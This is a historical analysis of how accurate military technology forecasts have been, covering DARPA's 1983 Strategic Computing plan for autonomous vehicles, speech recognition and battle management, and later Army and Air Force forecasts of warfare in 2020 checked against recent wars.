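In October 1983 DARPA published *Strategic Computing*, a ten-year plan to build machines that could drive, see, listen and give advice, with dates for each ability. It did not promise human-level machines, which most of the AI researchers in Michie's survey a decade earlier had expected to take more than twenty years. According to *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016), the excitement about AI in the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. One of them configured customers' orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year.

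DARPA's planners argued that the armed forces needed software that could adapt. They described a radar that was supposed to follow aircraft through any manoeuvre. In a recent conflict, pilots approached it in groups of four and then split up in four directions, and the radar wavered around the midpoint until it lost all four. Programmers at home needed several days to correct the fault. The planners thought people could change the rules of an expert system much faster.

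### Four layers and three applications

DARPA planned to spend $50 million on its Strategic Computing program in the 1984 fiscal year, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986. The plan's summary gives a total of about $600 million for the first five years, but a later chapter gives $500 million. The agency spent just over $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, according to Mediagust's blog post *What is DARPA's Strategic Computing Program?* (2019).

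The work had four main layers, supported by shared networks and research computers. Microchips were at the bottom. Above them came new computer architectures, including machines with 1,000 processors working at once, and then the AI functions, which were vision, speech, understanding of ordinary language, and expert systems. Three military applications were at the top:

- An autonomous land vehicle would find its own way across up to 50 km of country, at speeds of up to 60 km/h, and report on what it saw.
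- A pilot's associate would monitor a fighter aircraft's equipment, help to plan the mission and take spoken orders.
- A battle management system for an aircraft carrier group would estimate the enemy's intentions, suggest responses, simulate the results and write the orders.

In *Strategic Computing*, a history of the programme, Roland and Shiman (2002) trace this structure to a disagreement. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to pay for chips, architectures and AI research, and expected useful applications to follow. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, thought Congress would support the programme only if it named things soldiers could use by a certain date. In September 1983, while Kahn was in hospital, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had just joined the agency, rewrite the plan with more emphasis on applications. Kahn then supplied the timetables,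 asking experts in each field, most of whom already worked with DARPA, to be ambitious without promising the impossible.

### The timetable

The table shows the main goals. The vision and speech goals come from the plan and refer to fiscal years. The land vehicle goals come from *Developing Technologies for Army Autonomous Land Vehicles* (Leighty and Lane, 1985), a paper by two Army researchers.

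| Year | Land vehicle | Vision | Speech recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 2 km of paved road at up to 10 km/h | | |
| 1986 | 5 km of road at up to 20 km/h, avoiding fixed obstacles | Simple terrain with crude objects | 100 words from a known speaker, in severe noise |
| 1987 | 5 km of open desert at up to 5 km/h | | |
| 1988 | 20 km through a road network at up to 20 km/h, using landmarks | Landmarks matched to a map, in simple terrain | Sentences from 1,000 words, in low noise, after adapting to the speaker |
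| 1989 | 20 km of desert with obstacles, at up to 10 km/h | | Connected speech from 200 words, any speaker, in severe noise |
| 1990 | 20 km of woodland, and 50 km of roads at up to 50 km/h | Landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain | |
| 1992 | | Reconnaissance in a changing scene | Sentences from 10,000 words, any speaker, in moderate noise |

The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) gives a higher road speed goal for 1990, 80 km/h. Either DARPA lowered the goal after 1983 or one of the two figures is wrong.

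Expert systems in 1983 had about 2,000 rules on average and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA estimated that the land vehicle would need 6,500 rules for navigation, applied at 7,000 a second, and that the naval system would need 20,000. The final goal was a system of 30,000 rules that could run at up to five times real time, so that a commander could simulate a battle before it happened. DARPA warned that rules per second gave only a rough comparison, because later rules would be more complex.

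They also estimated how much computing the vehicle would need to see where it was going. One section of the plan gives 10 to 100 billion instructions a second and another gives a trillion. The most powerful conventional computers of the day ran at 30 to 40 million, so the vehicle needed a computer roughly 250 to 30,000 times as fast. The new computer also had to fit into 6 to 15 cubic feet and run on less than a kilowatt.

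### What the land vehicle did

Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, won the contract for the vehicle in August 1984. It mounted a ten-foot-high fibreglass box full of computers on an eight-wheeled chassis, with a video camera on top. In May 1985 the vehicle drove itself along 1,016 metres of road near Denver in 1,060 seconds, an average of about 3.5 km/h. It steered by camera for 870 metres and by stored data for the rest, when the software classed the camera image as unreliable. By the end of the year the vehicle had reached the 10 km/h that DARPA wanted.

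In 1986 DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle covered 4 km at 10 km/h, half the scheduled speed. In 1987 it reached 20 km/h and used a laser scanner to steer around obstacles engineers had placed on the road. That August it left the road and crossed open country using its own sensors, which no robot had done before. Over the next year it drove at 3.5 to 5 km/h among gullies, rocks and scrub oak, and completed about three-quarters of its runs. A person in a pickup truck drove the same course at 10 km/h.

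These results came from prepared trials. The National Research Council points out that the engineers chose cross-country routes without obstacles too small for the scanner, which could reliably detect only things at least two to three feet high. Ditches were a major problem. On roads, the software needed dry weather, daylight, clear edges and no sudden bends.

Road-following was harder than anyone at DARPA or Martin Marietta had expected. Roland and Shiman report that glare from the low autumn sun on polished pebbles in the tarmac confused the software, as did shadows, asphalt patches and dirt tracked onto the road by heavy vehicles. No single program worked everywhere. One assumed that the ground was flat, another handled hills but not curves, and a third that handled both ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. Carnegie Mellon researchers were testing a smaller vehicle whose software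 sometimes mistook tree trunks for roads, and they marked the edges of the real road with masking tape. The Denver engineers ran more than 400 tests in the two months before one demonstration. Success on the test track was therefore weak evidence that the vehicle could drive elsewhere.

DARPA ended the programme in about 1989, before the vehicle had reached the goals for 1988 and later. Other researchers soon reached the target speeds. By 1991 ALVINN, a neural network at Carnegie Mellon that learned to steer by watching a person drive, had exceeded 80 km/h on roads. Even for the higher of the two goals for 1990, the delay ratio is only 8/7, or 1.1. In the late 1980s a university team in Munich drove at 100 km/h on the autobahn with software that followed road edges but did not detect obstacles. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon team crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 2,797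 of 2,849 miles while people worked the accelerator and brakes, according to a team member's account in The Robot Report. Driving fast on a well-marked road turned out to be one of the easier goals, and much easier than detecting obstacles and deciding where to go next.

### The road races of 2004 to 2007

DARPA returned to driverless vehicles with a series of prize contests. In March 2004 it offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle was fastest over 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle, from Carnegie Mellon, travelled a little over seven miles before it got stuck. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford's car won in under seven hours, averaging about 19 mph. In November 2007 six vehicles completed a course of nearly 60 miles on the streets of a closed air base, where they had to obey California traffic rules among other robots and human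 drivers.

These races give the latest plausible dates for several of the goals of 1983. Delay ratios in the table count from that year.

| Goal | Met | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1985: paved road at 10 km/h | 1985 | 1.0 |
| 1986: road with obstacles at 20 km/h | 1987, approximately | 1.3 |
| 1987: open desert at 5 km/h | 1987–88, on about three runs in four | 1.0–1.3 |
| 1988: route through a road network | 2007 at the latest | At most 4.8 |
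| 1989: 20 km of desert with obstacles | No clear date | Unknown |
| 1990: 50 km of roads at up to 50 km/h | 2005 at the latest | At most 3.1 |
| 1990: 20 km of woodland | No clear date | Unknown |

The comparison isn't exact. DARPA gave the 2005 teams a file with thousands of closely spaced points along the route, so their cars did not have to choose a route, and most of the course followed existing tracks. The cars also used satellite positioning, which was not fully available until the 1990s. The planners of 1983 had expected vehicles to find their position by recognising landmarks, which is harder.

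The planners' estimate of the computing needed has held up better than their dates. Stanford's car had six ordinary processors, which together could run something like 10 billion instructions a second, the bottom of the plan's range. When the first programme ended in 1989, researchers had about 100 million a second, a hundredth of that minimum.

In 2026, driverless taxis carry passengers in several American and Chinese cities, on streets that the companies have mapped in detail. These taxis far exceed the road goals of 1988 and 1990. The Army's part of the plan is less advanced. No army routinely uses a vehicle that can cross 50 km of open country by itself, find a target and report on it, and remote operators steer most of the ground robots in Ukraine. If the target date for such a vehicle is taken to be 1993, when the programme ended, the delay ratio is already above 4.3.

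### Speech recognition and the two assistants

Speech recognition kept closest to the timetable. By 1987 a Carnegie Mellon system could recognise 1,000 words with over 90 per cent accuracy as fast as people spoke, according to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, an essay on the programme. The target date for 1,000 words was 1988, which gives a delay ratio of 0.8. IRUS, a program that the essay credits with a speech vocabulary of almost 5,000 words by 1986, interpreted typed questions, so its vocabulary does not measure progress in speech recognition.

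The score for the 10,000-word goal, set for 1992, depends on the conditions required. In DARPA's tests in 1992 and 1993, volunteers read newspaper sentences aloud in quiet rooms, and the best systems with a vocabulary of 20,000 words got more than one word in ten wrong. If that performance meets the goal, it came about a year late, a ratio of 1.1. If "moderate noise" means that a system had to understand anyone speaking in an ordinary place, a better date is about 2011, when voice assistants on phones became common, and the ratio is 3.1. The cockpit goal for 1989, which required a system to understand any pilot in severe noise, took longer still. The Eurofighter Typhoon, which entered service in 2003, responds to spoken commands, but each pilot first has to record voice samples for it.

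Measurement probably helped speech researchers. They could test rival systems on the same recordings and count the wrong words, so they knew each year how far they were from their goal. Vision researchers had no such measure for "complex terrain".

The pilot's associate never entered service. DARPA gave $13.2 million to a team led by Lockheed and $8.8 million to one led by McDonnell Aircraft. Both companies agreed to pay half the development costs because they hoped to win the contract for the Air Force's next fighter. In a simulator in March 1988, Lockheed's system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. The computing for a 30-minute flight took 180 minutes. The team expected faster computers to close that gap, and the Air Force hoped to have a version ready to fly within three years. After another successful demonstration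 in November 1989, the team began to prepare the system for the speed and uncertainty of real combat.

By 1991 it was clear that the system would not be ready. Besides being too slow, its five expert systems sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice, and the software could not recognise certain enemy manoeuvres or predict where they would lead. Sheila Banks and Carl Lizza, two Air Force officers who ran the project, wrote that year that it had "often needed nonexistent technology".

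Battle management went better. In 1985 DARPA's contractors set up computers in a room near the headquarters of the Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor and fed them the same reports the headquarters received. Naval officers tested each version and reported its faults. The first expert system, which tracked the readiness of ships and helped to assign them, arrived in June 1986. By 1987 tasks that had taken the staff 15 hours took as little as 90 minutes. A related system went to sea on a carrier in 1986, but it could not yet keep up with events.

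DARPA had planned more than the first system at Pearl Harbor, which dealt mostly with the Navy's own ships, whose condition the Navy already knew. Four other systems, for tasks such as comparing American and enemy strength and simulating campaigns, were further behind. The 1983 plan also included estimating what an enemy intends to do, which is much less certain than assessing one's own ships. Still, the Navy received something useful within five years of the plan, and the Air Force did not. A headquarters has room for large computers and can wait 90 minutes for an answer.

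### Applications outside the plan

DART, the best-known tool of the programme's era, was not one of the three applications. DARPA had contractors produce it during the build-up to the Gulf War in late 1990, to help planners schedule the movement of troops, vehicles and cargo from Europe and the United States to Saudi Arabia. Planners could see a schedule on a screen, change it and check within minutes whether the available ships and aircraft could carry it out. They produced plans in hours that would otherwise have taken weeks.

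DARPA officials later said that DART alone had repaid the agency's spending on AI over thirty years. The agency had an interest in saying so, and the value of faster scheduling in wartime is hard to put in dollars. The 1983 plan sets no date for anything like DART. It mentions "logistics management" once, in a list of other uses for the technology behind the naval system. DART therefore doesn't count as a success for the plan's goals, but it supports Kahn's argument that useful applications of general research are hard to name in advance.

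A study that the Army commissioned in 1981 suggested a hundred uses for robots and AI. Leighty and Lane note that the technology was too immature for many of them, but that most depended on the same few technologies. In 1983 a committee of the National Research Council reported to the Army on the same subject and sorted applications into those feasible within a few years and those up to about ten years away. Its early candidates included a machine to load tank guns, a sentry robot, and an expert system to help mechanics find faults.

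The expert system was the most successful of the three. By the mid-1990s, roughly a decade after the report, Army mechanics were using one to diagnose faults in the Abrams tank's engine. The Army began using robot vehicles to patrol a large ammunition depot in Nevada in about 2010, more than 25 years after the report. The Abrams tanks in service in 2026 still have a human loader. An automatic loader was clearly feasible, because Soviet tanks had carried them since the 1960s, but American commanders valued the fourth crew member, who also helps with maintenance and keeps watch. The committee was right about what was feasible, but feasibility alone did not determine what the Army chose to buy.

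### Waiting for the layer below

DARPA's planners deliberately linked the layers of their programme. Applications would create demand for better vision and speech, which would create demand for faster computers, and so on down to the chips. But an application could not be finished until all its components were ready.

A hypothetical application needs four components, each with an even chance of being on time or two years late, independently of the others. The average component is one year late, but the application is on time only if all four components are. The chance of that is 1 in 16, so the application's average delay is 2 × 15/16, or about 1.9 years. Experts who estimate each component correctly will still be too optimistic about the application if they assume its delay will match that of a typical component.

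The land vehicle was short of computing power from the start. In 1985 its image processor was almost fully occupied at 10 km/h, and could not analyse the camera's pictures and the laser's measurements at the same time. Leighty and Lane expected to replace it in mid-1986 with Warp, a parallel computer that Carnegie Mellon was building under another part of DARPA's programme. The road-following program that could handle both hills and curves had to wait for a faster machine.

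The order in which DARPA signed contracts made the problem worse. Martin Marietta received its contract in August 1984, and DARPA then added a demonstration for the following May. The researchers who were supposed to supply better vision software signed theirs between January 1985 and 1986, two of them three months after the vehicle's first drive. Roland and Shiman observe that this reversed the programme's logic, because DARPA funded the underlying research last. Martin Marietta could not wait, so it bought mostly standard equipment and wrote software for the next demonstration. The vision researchers were also supposed to use the vehicle as a test bed, but the engineers rarely had time to try out the researchers' work.

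DARPA could have started the applications later, but Cooper believed that Congress was paying for applications and would not wait for them. Roland and Shiman point out that managers therefore had to design vehicles and cockpits around components that did not exist. Using existing components would have been ordinary engineering rather than research.

The computers were delayed less than the vehicle. DARPA wanted a signal processor that could perform a trillion operations a second "by the end of a decade", which could mean 1990 or 1993. A supercomputer at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico passed that speed in December 1996, so the delay ratio is between 1.3 and 1.9. But that machine filled a large room, and DARPA had wanted the computers for its vehicles to fit into a few cubic feet.

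### Were the dates forecasts?

Clinton Kelly, the DARPA manager responsible for the land vehicle, deliberately set ambitious milestones for it. He and Ronald Ohlander, who managed vision research, had asked experienced researchers for a reasonable schedule. Kelly found their answers far too conservative and told Roland and Shiman that he "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected, and the published dates were a compromise that matched neither side's best estimate. Kelly still thought the schedule too easy, the researchers still thought it too hard, and Ohlander called it "a real stretch".

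The managers had other reasons to object to a simple score. Kahn believed that progress was too uncertain to predict where research would lead, and the plan describes its timetable as a "dynamic process" that would change with the technology. Banks and Lizza argued that the pilot's associate was meant to expose gaps in the technology and had done so. "Computer technology", a review of Roland and Shiman's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, calls it misleading to label the whole programme a failure, because few measures suit a programme with so many different aims.

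These are good defences of the spending but weaker defences of the dates. DARPA wrote that its goals were "achievable", and that each application should require an "aggressive but feasible" level of ability. That amounts to a forecast that engineers could reach the goals on time if Congress paid. Congress did pay, and total spending was roughly what the plan implied. DARPA's decision to stop the land vehicle early explains why that project missed its last few goals, but not why no other laboratory anywhere met them in the next ten years.

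Kelly's twenty per cent explains little of the gap. If he shortened the schedule by that much, researchers would have allowed 8.4 years instead of 7 for the drive along 50 km of roads. The delay ratio would then fall from 3.1 to 2.6, if the 2005 race was the first success. For the road network, researchers would have allowed six years instead of five, and the ratio would fall from 4.8 to 4.0. Both of the longer schedules would still have been too short by well over a decade.

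How far ahead a goal was set made more difference. Martin Marietta met the vehicle goals for 1985 to 1987 on time or about a year late, on a known course and with hundreds of rehearsals. The goals from 1988 on required the vehicle to choose its own route and handle unprepared ground, and in 1983 no laboratory had a method that needed only a faster computer to do this. Researchers did have such a method for recognizing speech in quiet rooms, and the goals for that were close to what was achieved, even nine years ahead.

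## 1986 to 2000: forecasts of warfare in 2020

The Air Force finished its fifth long-range study, Project Forecast II, in early 1986. Two more large official studies followed, the Army's STAR 21 in 1992 and the Air Force's New World Vistas in 1995. By then the Cold War had ended, and analysts, officers, a journalist and a novelist were describing how armies would fight in 2020. Two Army scientists later scored 81 of these descriptions and judged them about three-quarters right, a far better result than RAND's panel or Kahn and Wiener achieved.

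### Forecast II and robots without brains

General Lawrence Skantze, who led Forecast II, had worked on the 1964 Project Forecast as a captain. Goldstayn, one of the study's managers, reported in the briefing *Military Needs and Forecast II* that the group looked ten to twenty years ahead and chose 70 of the 2,000 ideas it considered. The 70 consisted of 39 technologies and 31 complete systems.

The planners expected artificial intelligence to spread widely and thought it "critical to almost every situation where large quantities of information are being managed", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF in the Twenty-first Century* (1986). They wanted much less from robots, which would have "good eyes and strong arms but virtually no brain-power". A person at a safe distance would see and handle objects through the robot, for example to repair a runway after a chemical attack.

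This aim was far more modest than DARPA's in 1983, and it turned out better. Because an operator made the decisions, nobody had to solve the vision and route-finding problems that held up the land vehicle. Within twenty years, American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan were using remote-controlled robots to inspect and destroy roadside bombs, but not to repair runways. The list of systems also included an uncrewed aircraft that could stay at high altitude for long periods. Global Hawk, an aircraft of this kind, first flew in 1998 and was operating over Afghanistan by the end of 2001. A third forecast was "brilliant" missiles that would find their own targets after launch. Britain's Brimstone, which uses radar to search for armoured vehicles, entered service in 2005, just within the twenty years.

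The planners' dates for computing and cockpits were less reliable. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Shortcuts to the Future* (1987) gave 1993 as the date for a digital computer that used light instead of electric current. University of Colorado researchers did demonstrate a small one in January 1993, but ordinary computers are still electronic. The Air Force also expected a full "virtual cockpit" in about 1996, with artificial intelligence, spoken commands and a helmet that displayed everything the pilot needed to see. The nearest equivalent is the helmet of the F-35 fighter, which entered service in 2015. That was 28 years after the article instead of the forecast 9, a delay ratio of 3.1. One Air Force laboratory had begun work on a computer the size of a coffee can that would perform a trillion operations a second on thirty watts. Engineers could buy a module with that performance in about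 2015.

Major David Glasgow, who managed the programme's follow-up, said the Air Force had checked the 1964 study and found it "extremely conservative" in almost every area, and he expected the same of Forecast II. But the magazine's examples were mostly successes, such as the C-5 transport and laser-guided bombs, and did not include the crewed hypersonic aircraft that the 1964 planners had expected to see in the 1970s. The "flagship" of Forecast II was another hypersonic craft, the National Aerospace Plane, which the government cancelled in the early 1990s before anyone had built one.

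Another reason the 1964 study neglected computers, according to the same article, is that its planners expected the electronics industry to develop whatever the Air Force would need. Relying on industry worked for large computers but not for the microchips inside weapons, as Turn had warned in the 1970s.

### STAR 21 and its marks

The Army's study began in 1988 and produced the National Research Council's *STAR 21* (1992), which forecast eight fields of technology about 15 years ahead and broader research trends about 30 years ahead. In *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21* (2008), Lyons, Chait and Willcox of the Defense Department's National Defense University checked how the forecasts had turned out. They did so at the request of the Army's chief scientist, interviewing senior Army scientists, including 19 at the Army Research Office, and grading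 each section from A to F.

The study as a whole earned about a C. Computer science, artificial intelligence and robotics also got a C, from Lyons and a university colleague. Electronics and sensors got a B. Among the longer-range sections, simulation got a B and "the information explosion" a C. Advanced manufacturing did worst, with a D, partly because the committee had expected armies to make spare parts and even computer chips near the front line.

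Within computing, the committee correctly predicted that networks would spread across the battlefield, and its forecasts for spoken commands and better links between people and machines were sound. It underestimated how quickly engineers would learn to spread work over many connected computers. It overestimated expert systems, on which DARPA had also relied, and expected software to recognise targets in images sooner than happened. In 2008 the Army could collect the images but still had no good way to interpret them. The special computer language the committee expected for controlling battles never appeared. The committee also took "smart" mines as the model for how military robots would develop, and did not foresee the jobs that soldiers gave robots, such as searching caves and dealing with bombs.

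The worst omissions were the World Wide Web, wireless communication, personal computers in almost every office and home, and the need to protect networks from attack. Lyons and colleagues were forgiving because few specialists had foreseen these changes and the committees finished before the first popular web browser appeared. Other volumes covered some apparent omissions, such as very small drones, which were in the report on aircraft.

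Lyons and colleagues sorted the topics into five lists. Of the 84 forecasts the committees made, 28 (a third) were about right, 6 were too cautious, 27 were too optimistic and 23 were wrong. The fifth list contains 22 developments that the committees missed. Few other scorings of military forecasts count omissions.

Some of the marks already look dated. Neural networks, programs that learn from examples, appear on both the "too optimistic" and "wrong" lists because the Army had found little use for them by 2008. In 2012 a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and nearly all current AI systems are neural networks. If 2012 counts as their arrival, the delay ratio is 20/15, or 1.3, which is late but far from absurd. The interviewees also said that RISC, a simplified processor design, had come and gone, although processors of that type were already running most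 of the world's mobile phones.

### New World Vistas, three years later

In December 1995 the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board published New World Vistas, 15 volumes that looked three decades ahead and marked the fiftieth anniversary of von Karman's report. New World Vistas acknowledged that most predictions become increasingly inaccurate after about a decade. It included the internet, wireless networks and hand-held satellite positioning, which STAR 21's technology forecasts had barely mentioned or left out. Lyons and colleagues point out that people were already using web browsers by then. This trend had been almost invisible three years earlier, so the Air Force's panel may have been no more far-sighted than the Army's.

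The board's best forecast about computing was that defence "will not be a driver of important technologies in this area". It expected the Air Force to buy ordinary commercial computers. It also expected commercial satellites, perhaps owned by international conglomerates, to do much of the world's surveillance. Since 2022 Ukraine's army has relied on SpaceX's Starlink satellites for communications and on images from private satellite companies.

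The board also wanted to cut planning time for operations from days to hours or minutes. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New World Vistas* (1996), this might require software that could interpret and translate spoken orders. The board thought such software was feasible because much military language is highly stylised. This claim was more careful than the one RAND's automation panel had made about translation in 1964.

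One forecast was of "uninhabited" combat aircraft, which pilots in a control centre in the United States would fly over satellite and fibre-optic links. Without a cockpit, designers could choose a shape that reflected at least 12 decibels less radar energy than existing aircraft, a factor of about 16. Detection range varies with the fourth root of the energy reflected, so a 12-decibel reduction would halve the distance at which an enemy radar could detect the aircraft and cut the area the radar covered to a quarter.

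The remote control centre arrived quickly, and by about 2003 crews in Nevada were flying armed Predator drones over Iraq and Afghanistan. But the Predator was a slow propeller aircraft, and the stealthy jet has taken much longer. An experimental one flew in 2002, but the Air Force then abandoned the programme. Prototypes of its next attempt, jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, first flew in 2025, thirty years after the forecast. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Shape of Things to Come*, the board also expected attacks from space to become feasible and affordable within thirty years, but no country has such weapons in service.

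### Eighty-one statements about 2020

Kott and Perconti, the chief scientist and the director of the Army Research Laboratory, wanted to know whether forecasts like these could guide research spending. They searched for works from 1990 to 2000 that described military technology in 2020, and kept five:

- *The War in 2020* (1991), a novel by Ralph Peters, an Army intelligence officer, which supplied 12 statements
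- a 1996 article by Newman in *US News & World Report* (20 statements)
- a 1996 think-tank report by Michael Vickers (16)
- papers from the Army After Next, a project run by Army officers in the mid-1990s (14), some of which looked ahead to 2025
- a book by Michael O'Hanlon, published in 2000 (33)

Kott and Perconti merged statements that came from more than one source, which left 81. They excluded statements about naval and air operations, statements about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and any too vague to check, such as a "growing role of information".

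Ten senior scientists, all civilian Army employees with doctorates and 20 to 30 years' experience, marked the statements. Each worked alone and could skip subjects outside their own field. They applied the TRL 8 test (a finished system that has passed its trials) to systems from any technologically developed country, and gave marks from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true". They gave 637 marks in all, about eight per statement and at least four for each.

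The average was 0.76. It varied widely between subjects.

| Subject | Average mark |
|---|---|
| Sensing and collecting information | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons that hit targets out of the firer's sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons fired at targets in direct view | 0.50 |

The 38 statements in the first three subjects, which are mainly about information, averaged 0.87, while the other 43, about physical effects, averaged 0.65. Thirty-six of the 38 information statements scored at least half marks, compared with 30 of the 43 physical ones. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 200 tries if the groups did not really differ. The pattern matches what Albright found for Kahn and Wiener's list.

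The two groups were not equally hard to score well on, however. O'Hanlon had predicted that laser weapons and electromagnetic guns would not be available on ground vehicles or aircraft, while other sources had predicted an airborne laser that could shoot down aircraft and an electromagnetic gun on a flying gunship. At most one statement in each of these two contradictory pairs could be true. All four statements were among the nine about weapons fired at targets in direct view, so that subject could not have scored above 7/9, or 0.78. This explains some of its low mark, but not all of it.

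### How hard were the statements?

The main weakness of the 0.76 figure is that several statements were already true, or nearly true, when written. O'Hanlon wrote in 2000 that a tank munition would be laser-guided, but Soviet tanks had been firing laser-guided missiles from their guns since the 1980s. His statement was therefore already true under Kott and Perconti's rule, which counted a system in any developed country. O'Hanlon also predicted that computers would be in wide use on the battlefield and that aircraft like JSTARS, a radar aircraft whose prototypes had followed Iraqi vehicles in 1991, would track enemy forces. These were reasonable things to put in a book about future warfare, but they give little evidence of whether anyone can forecast twenty years ahead. Kott and Perconti did not separate them from the harder statements or estimate how many a well-read officer would have got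 right by listing existing prototypes.

The choice of sources may also have raised the scores. Kott and Perconti picked the five works about two decades later, when they could already see which had aged well, and they praised the "uncanny accuracy" of some of the technologies in Peters's novel. They did set rules before scoring, such as requiring a stated date and enough technical detail, and they excluded one work they called prescient because it gave no date. But a novelist doesn't claim that his inventions will exist, and a forecaster who attaches conditions makes a different claim from one who doesn't. Kott and Perconti removed the conditions, which probably hurt O'Hanlon, who had discussed his uncertainties at length, more than it helped him.

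Every scorer worked for the Army, and the two organisers ran a laboratory for long-range research, which the Army has more reason to fund if it believes long-range forecasts are accurate. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, attributes much of the American military's faith in new technology to a "can-do" culture, rivalry between the services, and managers who exaggerate to win resources. But the people who gave STAR 21 a C also mostly worked for the Army, so employment alone can't explain the high marks. The difference between the forecasts probably mattered more, because STAR 21's committees had named particular alloys, chips and lasers, while many of the 81 statements described a general ability that several designs could provide.

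When the scorers disagreed, Kott and Perconti did not take the average. They chose the prevailing mark, giving extra weight to the scorers who knew the subject best and to clear published evidence. They printed the individual marks for three statements, which show what this can do:

| Statement | Marks | Average | Most common mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tank, gun or mortar will operate unmanned | Six of 1, one of 0.7, one of 0 | 0.84 | 1 |
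| A robotic ground vehicle will be used as a scout | Seven of 1, one of 0.7, one of 0.3 | 0.89 | 1 |
| A combat aircraft will use tilting rotors | Six of 0.5, one of 0 | 0.43 | 0.5 |

In all three cases the most common mark is higher than the average. Three examples are too few to tell how much the method raised the overall score, and Kott and Perconti say the final marks did not always match their own opinions.

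The timing of the study matters less. The scorers worked in about 2018, two years before the date most of the forecasts were for. If they counted only technology that already existed, they would have missed anything that arrived in 2019 or 2020, and the score would be slightly too low.

The forecasts' omissions could change this assessment more. None of the 81 statements mentions machine learning or the cheap drones from the civilian market that have probably changed ground combat more than anything else since 2020. Newman came closest, predicting palm-sized drones that would send pictures to front-line troops.

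O'Hanlon also scored his own forecasts and found a similar gap. In his Brookings book, he sorted military technology into 29 categories and expected revolutionary change in only two, computer hardware and computer software. In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, O'Hanlon (2018) concluded that he had been right about computers but should have added robotics, for which he had forecast only a "high" rate of change. He thought the thrust of his estimates was otherwise mostly correct. His error on robots was the opposite of DARPA's in 1983, when its planners expected too much of them too soon.

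### The defence, and the claim made to NATO

Kott and Perconti acknowledged most of these limits, including the vague wording of the forecasts. They defended the TRL 8 test by arguing that a system at that level can go into production if a war breaks out. They also thought it safer to assess several forecasters together than to judge one, who might be exceptionally gifted or lucky.

In *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, written for officers and officials, Kott (2019) argued more broadly that some numbers are even easier to forecast than abilities. For direct-fire weapons, from longbows to tanks, he calculated the maximum kinetic energy each could deliver per unit of time and per unit of its own weight. This figure doubled about every 60 years from 1300 to the 1830s, and about every 15 years since. If the trend holds, the figure for a weapon designed for twenty years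 from now should be about 2.5 times as high as today's (2^(20/15)). Like Martino's line for lamps, the curve doesn't show what sort of weapon will reach that level.

He also argued that better forecasting would have warned the Army against Future Combat Systems, because people should have been able to predict in the 1990s that the technology was decades away. This argument fits poorly with his own result, since many of the forecasts he scored came from the same years and Army officers helped write some of them. A forecast that a system will exist somewhere by 2020 can be right and still mislead an Army that plans to field it ten years earlier. His scoring method did not capture that kind of error, because a technology scored 1 whether it arrived in 2001 or 2018.

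Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies*, restated the finding for the NATO Defense College in Rome and described accuracy as "respectably high, 76% or better", depending on the definition. The higher figures come from the original study. If a statement needs only half marks to pass, 66 of the 81 pass, or 81 per cent. If it needs only to name a direction of research that has made progress and still receives funding, 72 pass, or 89 per cent. This second test measures whether a subject was promising, so a laser weapon that never worked could pass. Ten of the 81 statements got partial marks, seven of them exactly half, and about 70 per cent came entirely true.

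Even 70 per cent is far above the 14 per cent that another study reported for long-range forecasts, but that study counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened close to a named year, while Kott and Perconti accepted any year up to 2020.

### Three forecasts in real wars

Wars fought since 2020 are a harder test of these forecasts than TRL 8. The table scores three statements about machines that act without a crew or operator, each under a lenient and a strict reading. The lenient reading accepts anything that fits the words, while the strict one requires what most readers would have imagined. Delay ratios are measured from the source's publication date, with 2020 as the forecast date.

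| Statement | Lenient reading | Ratio | Strict reading | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tank, gun or mortar will operate unmanned (O'Hanlon, 2000) | Sentry gun in South Korea, about 2010 | 0.5 | Crewless tanks in regular service: not yet | At least 1.3 |
| Swarms of armed drones will destroy numerous ground targets (Vickers, 1996, and others) | Many drones used at once, 2020 | 1.0 | Drones that coordinate their own attack: small groups, 2025 | 1.2 |
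| A system will use automated target recognition (Newman, 1996) | Brimstone missile, 2005 | 0.4 | Weapons that reliably choose targets in ordinary surroundings: not yet | At least 1.2 |

In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked a Russian position near Kharkiv using only ground robots and aerial drones, with no infantry. Some of the robots carried machine guns, so the first forecast was correct as worded. But operators drove the robots by radio and aimed the guns, and most ground robots in Ukraine carry supplies, lay mines or bring back the wounded. Tanks on both sides still have crews. Drones have made tanks so vulnerable that commanders often keep them well behind the front. This vulnerability gives armies a strong reason to remove the crew, but also a reason to doubt whether a crewless tank is worth buying.

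The forecast about swarms was the most accurate. In the autumn of 2020 Azerbaijan destroyed large numbers of Armenian tanks, guns and air-defence launchers with armed drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they or their operators find a target. In one night in September 2025 Russia sent more than 800 drones against Ukraine, but each flew its own route, so this was a mass attack rather than a swarm of cooperating machines. By 2025 some Ukrainian units had software that let a few drones, often three, decide among themselves when each should drop its bombs, though a person still chose the target. Vickers and the others correctly expected large numbers of drones. Their wording leaves unclear how much cooperation they expected between them. Five years is a small error for a forecast made 24 years ahead.

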